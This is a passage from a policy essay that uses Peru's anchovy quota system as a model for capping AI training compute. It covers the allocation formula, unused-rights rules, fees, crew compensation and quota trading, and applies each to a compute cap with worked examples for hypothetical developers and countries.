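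Pachocki's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Unlike benchmarks, it doesn't saturate, and it comes from the same process that gives models most of their general ability. But it has several weaknesses as a basis for limits. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes the perplexity per token of Anthropic's models look better. Perplexity also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning.

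A developer could also cheat on the measurement, a problem that doesn't arise when sonar is used to measure anchovy stocks. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would appear far below the limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

The regulator would have to repeat its measurements often, whichever measure it chose. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Capability scores haven't accelerated nearly as much, and nobody is sure why. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration in April 2024,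 when growth in its index nearly doubled. A government that had fixed a ten-year schedule of quota cuts before either acceleration might have made the cuts too small.

Efficiency also keeps growing between surveys. At sixfold a year, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months and 1.6-fold in three. A cap that was right in January would be more than twice as high as it should be by the end of June. Shorter periods would reduce the drift, but large training runs can last for months, and developers need to know their allowance before they start. The regulator could instead announce a cap that falls every month at the expected rate, and correct the rate after each survey.

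### Who would run the survey, and what mistakes would cost

IMARPE is a state body with its own ships, but the nearest thing AI has to an independent survey depends on the developers' permission. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators a high level of access, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. However, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

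That is a good reason to keep the details secret, and an official survey would face the same problem. It could publish the efficiency index and keep the methods confidential. Its staff would need a legal right of access, so that a developer couldn't end the survey when it disliked the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will take in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would be useful practice for a public body, though Anthropic is free to change its mind.

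Dean and Larsen suggest that companies report their compute use every two weeks and that an outside auditor check a random sample of projects. With extra safeguards, they think the error in measured compute use could be about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat, which is smaller than the error in an anchovy survey. A regulator would make its worst mistakes in estimating what a unit of compute can achieve, because estimates of how fast that grows range from 1.9-fold to sixfold a year.

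Suppose the regulator assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and cuts the cap by 67% a year to match, but efficiency actually grows sixfold. Effective compute then doubles every year instead of staying constant. If the regulator assumes sixfold growth and the true rate is threefold, effective compute halves every year, so developers lose revenue and the public waits longer for better medicines and other benefits.

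These mistakes aren't equally easy to correct. A lower limit after a season of overfishing gives the surviving anchovy a chance to recover, but a tighter compute cap next year won't remove a dangerous model that somebody trained under a loose one. That favours caution, at least while the estimates disagree so much. However, an overly tight cap has a hidden drawback, because it leaves more unused methods available when the government relaxes it.

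*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having a way to update the threshold. The same advice makes sense for an aggregate cap. A regulator that also tested the strongest models directly could catch some cases where its efficiency index was wrong.

### Unused rights

An owner in Peru who doesn't land his full vessel quota can't carry the rest over to another season. This makes biological sense because the fish he leaves behind are still in the sea, where the next survey can count the survivors and their young, and the next limit can include them. If he also kept the right to the unused tonnage, he could claim some of the same fish twice.

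In the second season of 2010, the ministry closed the fishery early, and the fleet left about 1.28 million tonnes of its limit uncaught. The next season, it landed 3.65 million tonnes, 40% of an estimated stock of 9.2 million. If owners could have carried over the unused tonnage, they might have taken 54%.

Unlike uncaught fish, an unused compute permit leaves nothing for a survey to count, so that reason against carrying over unused quota doesn't apply. Carry-over would have a clear advantage, because a developer whose permits expired on 31 December might start a training run too early to avoid losing them. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference lets companies save allowances for a later year.

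Under a cap that shrinks to offset better algorithms, saved permits would be very valuable. Suppose a developer receives permits for 10²⁶ operations this year and, after an 83% cut, 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year. If it saves all of this year's permits, it can perform about 1.17 × 10²⁶ operations next year with the better algorithms, about seven times what the regulator intended. If several developers did this, they could undo the cut.

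The regulator could solve this by shrinking saved permits at the same rate as the cap. The developer would then have 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in the second year, equal to two years' allowances in effective compute. It could still use them all in one unusually large run, so the regulator would still need to limit the size of single runs.

Some carry-over on these terms would be safer than none, because a developer that stops a run when its model starts to behave dangerously should not lose its remaining permits. The regulator should also leave out Peru's penalty for persistent non-use, because a developer using less compute than its quota allows serves the purpose of the cap.

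## Who received the quotas, and by what formula

Peruvian boat owners still fish with quota shares based on a calculation the Ministry of Production made in 2008. Owners favored by that calculation have had a bigger allowance in every season since, and they have paid only a small fee for it, charged on the fish they land.

### Article 5, step by step

Article 5 of Legislative Decree 1084, printed in El Peruano's *Normas Legales* (2008), sets out the calculation. For a steel boat, the ministry starts with past landings. It takes each year from 2004 until the decree took effect in mid-2008, works out what percentage of the total catch the boat landed, and keeps the highest figure. Only anchovy caught north of latitude 16°S counts. The ministry then divides the boat's authorised hold capacity by the total capacity authorised for anchovy, and combines the two percentages:

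steel boat's index = 0.6 × best annual catch share + 0.4 × share of hold capacity

For a wooden boat licensed under Law 26920, the index is simply the best annual catch share. A final step turns the indices of both fleets into quota shares:

quota share = boat's index ÷ sum of all boats' indices

This last division is necessary because each boat's index is based on its own best year. If two boats take turns landing 60% and 40% of the catch, each has a best year of 60%, and their indices add up to 120%. Dividing by 1.2 gives each boat half.

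A hypothetical steel boat landed 0.11% of the catch in 2004, 0.12% in 2005, 0.15% in 2006 and 0.10% in 2007. Its hold is 400 cubic metres, out of a total of 200,000 for all boats, and the indices of all boats add up to 115%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | 0.6 × 0.15% | 0.09% |
| Hold capacity | 0.4 × 0.20% | 0.08% |
| Index | 0.09% + 0.08% | 0.17% |
| Quota share | 0.17% ÷ 1.15 | 0.148% |
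| Vessel quota at a limit of 2.5 million tonnes | 0.148% × 2,500,000 | about 3,700 tonnes |

Some later papers give the reference period as 2004 to 2007. The shorter period may come from the implementing regulation, El Peruano's *Aprueban Reglamento del Decreto Legislativo N° 1084* (2008), which uses those years in its rules for special cases. If a boat had no recorded catch in those years through no fault of its owner, the ministry gave it the average catch share of boats with the same hold capacity. A boat that had replaced an older one was credited with the older boat's catches.

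The final step multiplies a vessel's share by the catch limit for the season. For example, the steel boat *Carmen Judith 4* has a share of 0.808572% in the southern fishery, where the limit for the first season of 2025 was 251,000 tonnes, so its quota was 2,029.516 tonnes.

The southern shares don't seem to come from the same 60/40 formula, though. *Don Ole*'s hold is five times the size of *Carmen Judith 4*'s, but its quota is only about a quarter as large. *C&Z 7* has a hold of 355 cubic metres and a share of 0.0009%, or 2.3 tonnes. If hold capacity had counted for 40%, a boat of that size would have started with roughly 0.06%. Either the ministry gave capacity little or no weight in the south, or later transfers and the penalty for unused quota have reduced the boat's share.

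### What each weight rewarded

The weight on past catches favoured the owners who had done best in the race for fish. The ministry used each boat's best year instead of an average, which protected owners whose boats had spent a season under repair but also favoured boats with erratic catches over boats with steady ones. The invented boat above averaged 0.12% of the yearly catch over four years. A boat with the same hold that landed exactly 0.12% every year would have received about 11% less quota.

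The weight on hold capacity is harder to defend. Suppose two steel boats each had a best-year share of the catch of 0.15%, but one has a hold of 300 cubic metres and the other 500. The smaller boat made better use of its space, yet its index is 0.15% and the bigger boat's is 0.19%. At a limit of 2.5 million tonnes, the bigger boat gets 870 tonnes more. That would be worth about $137,000 a season at the steel fleet's estimated profit of $157 a tonne in the first season of 2011.

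Under the formula, a boat could receive a quota without having caught anything. On a plain reading of Article 5, a steel boat with a hold of 400 cubic metres and no catch record would have received about 1,740 tonnes for its capacity alone. A wooden boat that had landed 0.05% of the catch in its best year would have received 1,090 tonnes.

The government gave extra quota to the owners of surplus boats, although it had complained that there were a billion dollars' worth of them. The ministry itself had authorised the boats' hold capacity, and banks had lent against the boats, so owners would have fought hard against a rule that ignored capacity. The extra quota also didn't keep surplus boats at sea, because an owner could scrap one and move its share to another. It may have won some of the industry's consent to a smaller fleet. But the shares add up to 100%, so owners who had invested more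 carefully got a smaller allowance.

Owners could not gain quota by building bigger boats in response to the decree, because the ministry used the last list of hold capacities it had published before the law took effect. But they might have seen the reform coming, since the fisheries vice-ministry had proposed transferable quotas by about 2002, according to the conservation group EDF. Any owner who took the proposal seriously had a reason to fish hard and keep old capacity registered. The number of active steel boats was flat from 2006 to 2008, which is some evidence against a late rush, though it doesn't show how hard each boat fished.

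The steel fleet received roughly 80% of the quota, slightly less than the more than 85% of the catch it had landed before the reform. The formula alone can produce such a drop. Suppose steel boats had 80% of the hold capacity and landed 85% of the catch, and their best years were 20% above their average. Their indices would add up to 93%. If wooden boats' catches varied more, with best years 50% above average, their indices would add up to 22.5%, and the steel fleet would receive 81% of the quota. So the weight on capacity, which helped individual steel owners with underused boats, may have slightly reduced the steel fleet's overall share.

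### Disputes and the reserve

EDF counts 1,763 vessels and 835 owners as eligible, about 600 more vessels than landed northern-central anchovy in the first season of 2008. Part of the gap could be because the decree also covered permits still being processed and unused hold capacity awaiting a new boat.

The ministry published provisional shares in December 2008 and gave owners five working days to object. They could object only on the grounds that the ministry had picked the wrong best year or made an arithmetical mistake. Owners could still appeal against the final list and go to court, and the ministry expected some of them to win.

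The shares already add up to 100%, so if a court awards one boat an extra 0.1%, every other share has to shrink by about a thousandth, and a boat with 4,000 tonnes loses four. To avoid recalculating the whole list after each ruling, the ministry held back up to 2.2% of the quota, or 55,000 tonnes at a limit of 2.5 million. Ministerio de la Producción's *Decreto Supremo N° 017-2009-PRODUCE* (2009) shows that the purpose was mainly legal, although EDF describes the reserve as a way to keep some flexibility. The reserve consisted of shares tied to lawsuits, lapsed permits and hold capacity that owners hadn't yet put into a boat, and the ministry drew on it when an owner won a case or completed a replacement.

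### Crews, wooden boats and FONCOPES

Crews and many owners of wooden boats opposed the reform. Companies that could land the same fish with fewer boats would need fewer crews. An owner with one wooden boat had no second boat to combine quota with, and he would be competing with companies that could concentrate their quota on their best steel boats. The government made concessions to both groups. It kept steel and wooden quota separate and, for the first two years, left the pooling of wooden boats' quota under older rules. It also barred owners from using the smaller fleet as grounds for collective dismissals until workers had been given two years to choose a way to leave.

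The decree created FONCOPES, a legally private fund for those workers. The World Bank had lent money for the quota programme, but the decree made the quota holders pay for the fund. Each owner contributed to the running costs in proportion to his quota share, and paid for the benefits of any of his workers who joined. Four of the eight board members represented owners, two represented workers, and the other two came from the ministry and the national industrial training service.

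A crew member could retrain for another job, train to start a small business or, from the age of 50, retire early. If he left for one of the training programmes, his employer paid him 2.25 months' wages for each year of service, up to 18 months' wages. A deckhand on 2,000 soles a month therefore received 36,000 soles whether he had worked for eight years or 20. Trainees could also get up to three years of free training, with a fifth of their old wage for up to two of those years. Early retirees received half their old wage in the first year, within limits, and less each year until they turned 55.

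To get these terms, a worker had to resign, give up his seaman's book and stay off anchovy boats for five years. His employer also had to have withdrawn the boat he worked on, or agree to let him join. Workers at the fishmeal plants didn't qualify, although the reform changed their work too.

By 2013 the fund had collected $10 million, according to EDF, and had helped 350 fishermen retire and 400 move to other work. Between the first seasons of 2008 and 2011, 288 boats left the northern-central fishery. If each had carried a crew of ten, about 2,900 jobs disappeared, and the 750 people the fund helped equal roughly a quarter of that number. Some of the other fishermen presumably found work on the remaining boats, which fished on more days and paid their crews more per tonne.

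The ministry had strong ways to make owners pay. It could keep a boat in port if the owner hadn't paid the benefits he owed, and an owner couldn't move quota to another vessel until his contributions were up to date.

### Who captured the gains

Peruvian law treats fish as the property of the nation, and boat owners pay a fee, the *derecho de pesca*, to catch them. *Fishing Rights* (2013) notes that economists would base this fee on the rent, the profit that the scarce fish yield, but that the government had fixed the fee for ten years. It also estimates the rent for 2011.

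The freeze was part of a bargain in the decree. The fishmeal plants would pay a temporary levy of $1.95 on each tonne of fish they received, to help repair the crews' failing pension scheme. The government would not change the fishing fee while the levy lasted, which could be up to ten years. The freeze benefited the boat owners because the price of anchovy nearly doubled between 2008 and 2013.

From 2006 to 2019, the fee owners paid on each tonne of anchovy they landed was 0.25% of the export value of a tonne of fishmeal, according to Silva Vivanco in *Propuesta de un sistema de derechos de pesca*. After the reform, a tonne of anchovy sold for about 17% of the price of a tonne of meal, so the fee came to around 1.5% of a boat's revenue. The steel fleet's profit in 2011 was about 64% of revenue, so the fee was equal to a little over 2% of profit. Owners also paid ordinary taxes, and 2011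 was a very good year, but most of the rent clearly stayed with the companies.

The freeze ended on 28 June 2018. In April 2019 the ministry proposed a fee of 0.54% and expected annual revenue to rise from 52 million soles to 112 million, according to Ministerio de la Producción's *Edición Especial Derechos de Pesca* (2019). Half of the money goes to regional and local governments, and the rest pays for research, inspection and planning. The government settled on 0.43%, which would bring in about 89 million soles on the same assumptions. Andina's *Second anchovy season in Peru sees highest quota in history* (2019) reported that owners first paid the fee in the second season of 2019.

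*Los nuevos derechos de pesca del recurso anchoveta para chi* puts the increase at 73% and argues that the state gave in to public pressure, then looked for an analysis to justify its decision. That may be a fair criticism of the procedure, but it doesn't show that the new fee is too high. By the arithmetic above, the fee would still take only about 4% of profit in a year like 2011. Silva Vivanco objects to the flat rate. She finds economies of scale in anchovy fishing, so larger operations can land a tonne more cheaply, and she recommends different rates for different parts of the fleet.

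The decree also offered owners a contract that guaranteed the quota system for ten years. The government could still follow IMARPE's advice on protecting the stock, so the contract didn't guarantee any tonnage. Under Article 6, the shares last as long as the quota system does, even after the contract ends. After the ten years, the government raised the fee but kept the same division of the quota. In 2025 the ministry was still setting each vessel's tonnage by its share.

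Chile has not settled who should hold its quotas. A 2013 law let companies keep their historical quotas as "class A" licences. *Un proyecto plenamente constitucional* (Couso and Boettiger, 2019) discusses a later bill to replace the renewal of licences with auctions, which started an argument over the rights of existing holders. Free quotas are hard to take back because companies soon borrow and invest on the assumption that they will keep them.

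### Three AI developers under Peru's formula

A government could apply Article 5 to AI by replacing a vessel's best annual catch share with a developer's best annual share of training compute, and the vessel's hold capacity with the developer's share of installed AI chips. Suppose there are three developers. Aster has led the industry for years. Birch trains models as good as Aster's with a third of the compute. Cedar started recently but has bought many chips.

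| Developer | Training compute, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Installed chips | Index | Quota share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 80% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 68% | 60.7% |
| Birch | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 16% | 14.3% |
| Cedar | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 28% | 25.0% |

Under a combined compute cap of 10²⁷ operations a year, Aster could use about 6.1 × 10²⁶, Birch 1.4 × 10²⁶ and Cedar 2.5 × 10²⁶.

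Aster does well because the formula includes data from year 1. Its share of training was falling quickly, and the quota stops that decline. Birch loses almost a third of its share because it is efficient. If it had needed as much compute as Aster in year 3, and three times as many chips as it has, its quota share would have been 29%.

Cedar gets more than the 20% it used in year 3, but it was growing fast and owns 40% of the chips. If only past training counted, it would get 16.7%. So the weight on capacity, which rewarded waste in Peru, can help a newcomer that has already built its data centres. A company founded a month after the cut-off would get nothing under either rule.

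A new fishing company in Peru has to buy an existing boat, because the decree keeps the 1992 ban on adding to the fleet's hold capacity. The decree also bans new ordinary fishmeal plants, which protects existing plants from competition. Keeping newcomers out does little harm in a fishery, since they would land the same anchovy as the old companies. It could do much more harm in AI, where a newcomer may have a better or safer way to build models. A government could set aside part of the compute cap for entrants, much as Peru set aside 2.2% for owners who won in court.

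Developers would also try to influence the figures. Suppose the three developers' total for year 3 was also 10²⁷ operations, and Cedar learns early enough that the year will count. It repeats old training runs until it has doubled its compute for the year. That wastes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but it raises Cedar's quota share from 25% to 30%, worth 5 × 10²⁵ operations a year. After four years the extra quota has made up for the waste, and any extra quota after that is a net gain. Aster and Birch could do the same, and if all three doubled their training, nobody's share would change.

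Repeating old runs would be harmless, but a developer would more likely use the extra compute to train stronger models, so announcing a cap could bring forward the danger the cap was meant to delay. If the government also based the cap on recent use, this extra use would raise it.

Basing quotas on a past period would keep developers from increasing their training compute to win a larger share. Peru largely did this, but it had reliable records for the period it chose. Independent companies began monitoring landings in 2004, the first year that counts in the formula, and the decree requires the ministry to use their records. No outside body has kept a comparable record of training compute. A government would have to reconstruct one from chip purchases, cloud bills and company accounts, and each developer would argue for the method that suited it best. If the government instead started measuring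 first and divided the cap later, developers would know in advance that using more compute could earn them a larger quota.

Grandfathering, the free allocation of rights by past use, is less harmful when a government does it only once. If it recalculated the shares every few years, a developer would have to keep using compute to protect its future quota, and one that found a way to train with less would lose quota at each recalculation. Bornstein and Bedi object that grandfathering discourages efficiency, and this is probably the strongest version of that objection. Peru avoided most of the problem by fixing the shares, though it still penalizes owners who repeatedly leave quota unused.

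### Auctions, equal shares and risk weights

The main alternative is to sell the rights. CentroCompetencia's *El Proyecto de Nueva Ley de Pesca* (2025) argues that Chile's government should auction all of the quotas once scientists have set a total catch limit, because an auction is more efficient than allocating them by past catch.

Suppose a government divides the cap of 10²⁷ operations into ten equal blocks, each good for one year. The developers bid for them, offering less for each extra block:

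| Developer | Bids for successive blocks ($ million) | Blocks won |
|---|---|---|
| Aster | 900, 800, 700, 600, 500, 400 | 5 |
| Birch | 1,000, 800, 600, 300 | 3 |
| Cedar | 700, 500, 300 | 2 |

The ten highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid, $400 million a block. Birch does much better than under Peru's formula, because it gets more out of each operation and can afford to bid more. The public receives $4 billion. Under Peru's formula, the developers would have kept that money, and Aster would have received its 60.7% share, worth $2.4 billion a year, for free.

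If the developers could trade freely, they might end up with the same five, three and two blocks however the government first allocated them. Aster would sell its spare compute to Birch, and the choice between an auction and a free allocation would mostly determine who got the $4 billion. Where rules restrict trade, as they do in Peru, the initial allocation also affects who uses the rights.

In an auction, a rich developer might buy blocks it doesn't need to keep them from a rival, so CentroCompetencia would limit the percentage of quota that any one bidder can win. For compute, such a limit would also help restrain the largest training runs. Another drawback of auctions is that the developer that bids the most for an operation may be the one that can get the most dangerous capabilities out of it.

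Equal shares would give each of the three developers a third. This rule is simple, and nobody could gain by using more compute before the cut-off. But the government would first have to decide who counts as a developer. If any registered company qualified, Aster could split itself into five to claim more shares. If only companies above some threshold qualified, small ones would rush to reach it.

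A government could also adjust the shares for safety, by dividing each developer's index by a risk multiplier like the one in Christoph's proposal. With multipliers of 1.5 for Aster, 0.8 for Birch and 1 for Cedar, the results would compare with the other rules as follows:

| Rule | Aster | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past training compute only | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Peru's formula | 60.7% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
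| Peru's formula with risk weights | 48.6% | 21.4% | 30.0% |
| Auction | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Because these shares add up to 100%, the total compute stays at the cap whatever the ratings are. If a developer gained quota by improving its security, its rivals would lose some, so they would have good reason to challenge every rating. Peru's ministry could limit objections to two simple kinds of mistake because its formula used only landings and hold sizes. A regulator that judged safety would need a much fuller appeals process and probably a bigger reserve.

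The case for giving rights away is weaker for compute than it was for anchovy. Free quota compensated Peru's owners for boats the reform made worthless, but developers could still earn money from surplus chips. Free rights might be worth giving if developers would otherwise leave for another country, as Bornstein and Bedi fear, or if the cap couldn't pass without the industry's support. In either case, the government could give most rights away at first and auction a larger share each year, on a schedule announced at the start.

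A fee is another way to recover some of the value. Peru's experience suggests that the government shouldn't set the fee for a decade before anyone knows what the permits are worth. It could tie the fee to the price at which developers trade permits, or auction a few permits each year to discover that price. The money might pay for outside safety testing. The regulator could withhold permits from any developer that hadn't paid the fee, as Peru can keep an owner's boats in port until he has paid his workers' benefits.

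Peru's contracts are a better model for how long the rights should last. A compute regulator could promise developers their percentage for several years while staying entirely free to lower the total. It should also specify what happens when the promise ends, since Peru's decree didn't, and Chile had to argue about it afterwards.

### Dividing a cap between countries

Peru never had to divide an anchovy limit with another government. Even in the south, where Chile fishes the same stock, each country manages its own fleet. An international compute cap would have to be divided among countries before any government could allocate rights to companies.

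Two simple ways to divide training-compute quotas among countries are by population and by the compute each country already has. Suppose an agreement covered only the United States, with about 340 million people, and China, with about 1.4 billion, and that the United States had 82% of their combined AI compute. The United States would receive about 20% of the quotas if they were divided by population and 82% if they were divided by existing compute.

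| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Current holdings | 82% | 18% |
| Population | 20% | 80% |
| Equal halves | 50% | 50% |
| 60% holdings, 40% population | 57% | 43% |

China would reject a division by compute holdings, arguing that American export controls had kept its holdings down and that the rule would reward the United States for imposing them. The United States would reject a division by population, arguing that it would have to shut down most of its training while China expanded. A weighted mix of the two, like Peru's 60/40 formula, could produce almost any result in between, but there is no mathematical reason to call one set of weights fairer than another.

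The same dispute would arise over Plan A's cap on robots, with the sides reversed. China is ahead in robots, so the United States would object to dividing the cap by how many robots each country has when the agreement begins. Dividing it by population would reduce China's lead. There is no obvious compromise, and the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Negotiating the two caps together might help, because each country could make concessions on the cap where it is ahead, but it could also delay the compute cap, which is more urgent.

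Dividing quotas by current computing capacity would encourage countries to build more before the cut-off, just as it would encourage companies. International talks can last for years, and each government would have reason to add data centres during them. The negotiators could set the cut-off at a date before the talks began, but they would need capacity figures for that date that both sides believed.

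They would also have to decide which country's quota a training run counts towards. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the operations could count towards the American quota, because the company is American, or towards the host country's, because the data centre is there. Counting by location would let a company use up another country's quota, and a host with a large quota and no leading developers of its own could rent out its quota. Counting by nationality would stop that, but a developer might then move its headquarters to a country with unused quota.

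Once the countries had agreed on their shares of the cap, they wouldn't all need to distribute them the same way. One government could auction its share and another could give it to existing developers. But the free allocation would work as a subsidy, and companies that had to pay would complain that their foreign rivals didn't.

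## Which quotas could be traded

Trade can change who uses quotas, however a government first shares them out. Peru allowed some kinds of trade and banned others, and the ministry has loosened the rules several times since 2009.

### The ways to move quota

The simplest way to transfer quota between boats is for an owner to fish several boats' quotas with fewer boats. Article 9 of the 2008 decree limits an owner's total catch to the sum of his boats' quotas. Before each season, he gives the ministry a list of the boats he will use, and the ministry suspends the others' permits until the season ends. An owner whose three boats have quotas of 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000 tonnes can leave two in port and land all 10,000 tonnes with the first. The ministry credits the catch to all three boats in proportion to their shares, so the idle boats' quotas are recorded as used.

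Owners can also form an association and pool their quotas in the same way. Each keeps his own permit and share, and they agree on who will fish. They also share liability in proportion to their shares, which gives each owner a good reason to find out how the others fish. If two owners with shares of 0.3% and 0.1% form an association and it is fined $100,000, the smaller owner pays $25,000 even if his boat never left port.

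Leasing a boat is another way to rent quota, since PRODUCE (2009) accepted a registered lease as proof of the right to use the vessel's quota. Tveteras and colleagues say a rental can last at most three years, although the decree sets no such limit.

An owner can permanently move a boat's share to their other boats only by taking that boat out of the anchovy fishery. The owner can scrap the boat, convert it so that it can't fish, or get permission to use it for other species. Any bank with a mortgage on the boat must agree, because a boat without a quota is worth much less. The owner also can't have unpaid fines.

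A quota share normally stays with its boat. Under the implementing regulation, El Peruano's *Decreto Supremo N° 021-2008-PRODUCE* (2008), anyone who buys a vessel also acquires its quota and fishing permit. If a lender forecloses on a boat, the quota passes automatically to the new owner, provided he already holds a valid anchovy permit. An owner who wants only the quota can therefore buy the boat, scrap it and add its share to his own fleet. This takes longer than buying the quota directly, but the result is much the same.

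An owner can't use this method to move quota between the steel and wooden fleets, because a wooden boat's share can go only to another boat licensed under the same law. He also can't move quota between regions, because each share covers anchovy from only one region, either the northern-central or the southern.

The rule against moving quota between regions protects the fish. The southern limit in the first season of 2025 was 251,000 tonnes. If owners had also used 50,000 tonnes of northern-central quota in the south, the fleet could have exceeded that limit by about 20% without any owner exceeding his own quota.

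### Use it or lose it

Under Article 6, an owner loses part of his share if he leaves more than 20% of his quota uncaught in each of four consecutive seasons. The ministry cuts the share by the average percentage he left uncaught and divides the amount cut among the other holders in proportion to their shares.

Suppose a boat has a share of 0.2% and its owner leaves 25%, 30%, 40% and 25% of the quota uncaught over four seasons. The average is 30%, so the share falls by 30%, to 0.14%. If he had left 60% uncaught in three seasons and 15% in the fourth, he would have kept his whole share.

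Kroetz and colleagues describe a much more lenient rule, in which a vessel is at risk only if it catches less than 20% of its quota for four seasons. An owner who always landed half his quota would be safe under that rule, but would lose half his share under the decree's wording.

An older rule required each boat to fish at least once every two years. This would have undermined the pooling of quota, because owners would have had to send surplus boats to sea occasionally to keep their rights. PRODUCE exempted boats that an owner had left off his list from this rule, and began to apply the four-season test to each owner's total instead of to each boat.

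The test could still penalize owners for events outside their control, such as an early closure. In 2015 the ministry gave itself the power to exclude abnormal seasons from the count if it had scientific evidence for doing so. The first season of 2026, which the ministry suspended in June, would be an obvious candidate for exclusion.

### Easier transfers after 2010

At first, owners couldn't move a share permanently until they had scrapped the old boat or found another permitted use for it, which could take a long time. PRODUCE (2010) let them move the share sooner by putting the hull in a certified warehouse, then gave them 12 months to scrap it or find it another permitted use. Owners who missed the deadline couldn't fish the combined share or the original ones until they had applied again. Under the same rules, if a boat stayed off the list for more than two seasons while its crew were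 still entitled to choose a retraining or retirement programme, the owner had to move its share permanently or put the boat back on the list.

The ministry later extended the deadline to 24 months, then abolished the warehouse procedure in December 2014. The procedure had required up to four applications, and owners could get much the same benefit more cheaply by listing fewer boats each season.

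More importantly, the 2014 rules also let owners export a boat, or sell its hull to someone replacing another vessel, and move the quota share to their remaining boats. Owners still can't sell a share without its boat.

In June 2015 the ministry let changes to shares take effect during a season, instead of making owners wait for the next one. It also stopped requiring owners to get a certificate from FONCOPES, the crews' fund, showing that they had followed the proper procedure with the boat's workers. The system is now closer to individual transferable quotas than it was in 2009, but the barriers between fleets and regions remain.

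### What owners did with the rules

Owners concentrated their quota on fewer boats. In the landings record that Kroetz and colleagues used, the average steel boat's landings rose by 78%, from 4,553 tonnes in the first season of 2008 to 8,111 in the first season of 2011, while the steel fleet's total catch rose by only 17%. The average wooden boat's landings rose by 37%, from about 1,050 tonnes to 1,430.

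Owners of wooden boats seem to have become more flexible after their two years under the older pooling rules ended. In the second season of 2010, 495 wooden boats landed 150,000 tonnes. In the second season of 2012, only 331 boats landed 129,000 tonnes. The active boats were larger on average, so mostly the smaller ones stayed in port. Most of the boats that stayed in port returned the next season.

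Pooling probably explains part of this, but the two seasons also differed in other ways. In 2012 owners knew beforehand that the limit was very low. In 2010 they set out under a much higher limit, and the ministry closed the season early.

Peru has no formal market in quota, and owners don't have to publish what they pay each other, so economists have to work out what a tonne should rent for:

rental value = price of a tonne of anchovy − cost of landing one more tonne

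If quota rented for less than the profit on one more tonne of fish, an owner would want to rent more and keep fishing. Kroetz and colleagues cite two estimates, of about $100 and $103 a tonne. They calculate a higher average profit for the steel fleet in 2013, at $115 a tonne in one season and $138 in the other. They would expect this gap, because the last tonnes a boat lands usually cost more to catch than the average tonne.

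Renting quota creates a gain when one owner can fish at a lower cost than another. Suppose anchovy sells for $235 a tonne, and one owner can land an extra tonne for $100 while another needs $150. The second owner makes $85 by catching the tonne himself, or $103 by renting out the quota for it. The first owner makes $32 after paying the rent and his fishing costs. Together they are $50 better off, which is the difference between their fishing costs, and the total catch stays the same.

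Rents like these make quota valuable even to an owner who doesn't fish. At $103 a tonne, the owner of a wooden boat with a quota of 1,500 tonnes could earn about $155,000 in a season while the boat stayed in port.

The rules put no cap on how much quota one company can hold within a fleet and region. A few large companies already dominated the industry when the quotas began, after what Tveteras and colleagues describe as a decade of consolidation. So quotas didn't start the concentration, though they gave companies another reason to buy each other's boats. Kroetz and colleagues measured concentration by boat rather than by company, so it is harder to tell from the landings record how much further the industry has consolidated.

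### Freer trade and small owners

Tveteras and colleagues argue that fully transferable quotas would have reduced overcapacity further and encouraged more valuable products, as they did in other fisheries. The overcapacity that remained in 2013 supports their argument, and so does the fact that the fleet whose owners could most easily combine quota shrank faster.

But they may overestimate how much the restrictions mattered, because an owner could already buy and scrap a boat within the same fleet, and the later changes made that easier. The largest remaining gain would probably come from letting companies with steel boats buy wooden boats' quota, which many owners of wooden boats feared when the government proposed the reform.

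Owners of wooden boats have mixed interests in the barrier that keeps their quota from moving to steel boats. Suppose an owner with 1,500 tonnes of quota wants to retire and rent it out. Another wooden-boat owner would pay $100 a tonne each season, and a steel company with lower costs would pay $120. The barrier costs the retiring owner $30,000 a season. It mainly helps the people who work on wooden boats or repair them, who would lose their living if the quota moved to steel boats.

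The barrier also applies to types of hull rather than to owners, so nothing in the decree stops a large company from buying wooden boats, or one wooden-boat owner from buying out his neighbours. If the government's main aim was to keep small owners in business, a cap on holdings would have worked better. If it wanted to preserve a wooden fleet and the jobs that go with it, the barrier makes sense, even though it leaves some extra capacity.

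### Two permits, one training run

The argument from Peru depends on the assumption that trade improves how holders use their rights. This is plausible for anchovy, and a sale does little harm to the fish stock as long as the quota stays within its region.

Compute permits differ from fishing quotas because a developer can combine several permits into one larger training run. If two developers each hold a permit for 10²⁶ operations and one sells to the other, the buyer can train one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations instead of two models with 10²⁶ each.

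Whether this raises or lowers the overall risk depends on how quickly danger grows with size. A simple way to express it is

risk of a run = *k* × compute^*a*

where *k* sets the general level of risk and *a* sets how steeply it rises. As long as the risks are small enough to add together, combining *n* equal permits into one run multiplies the total risk by *n* to the power *a* − 1.

| Value of *a* | Total risk after combining two permits | After combining ten |
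|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 10 times |

If each run of 10²⁶ operations has a 1% chance of producing a disaster and *a* is 2, two separate runs carry a total risk of about 2%, while the combined run carries 4%. If a dangerous ability appears only above some threshold, such as 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, combining the runs increases the risk even more sharply, because only the combined run would reach the threshold.

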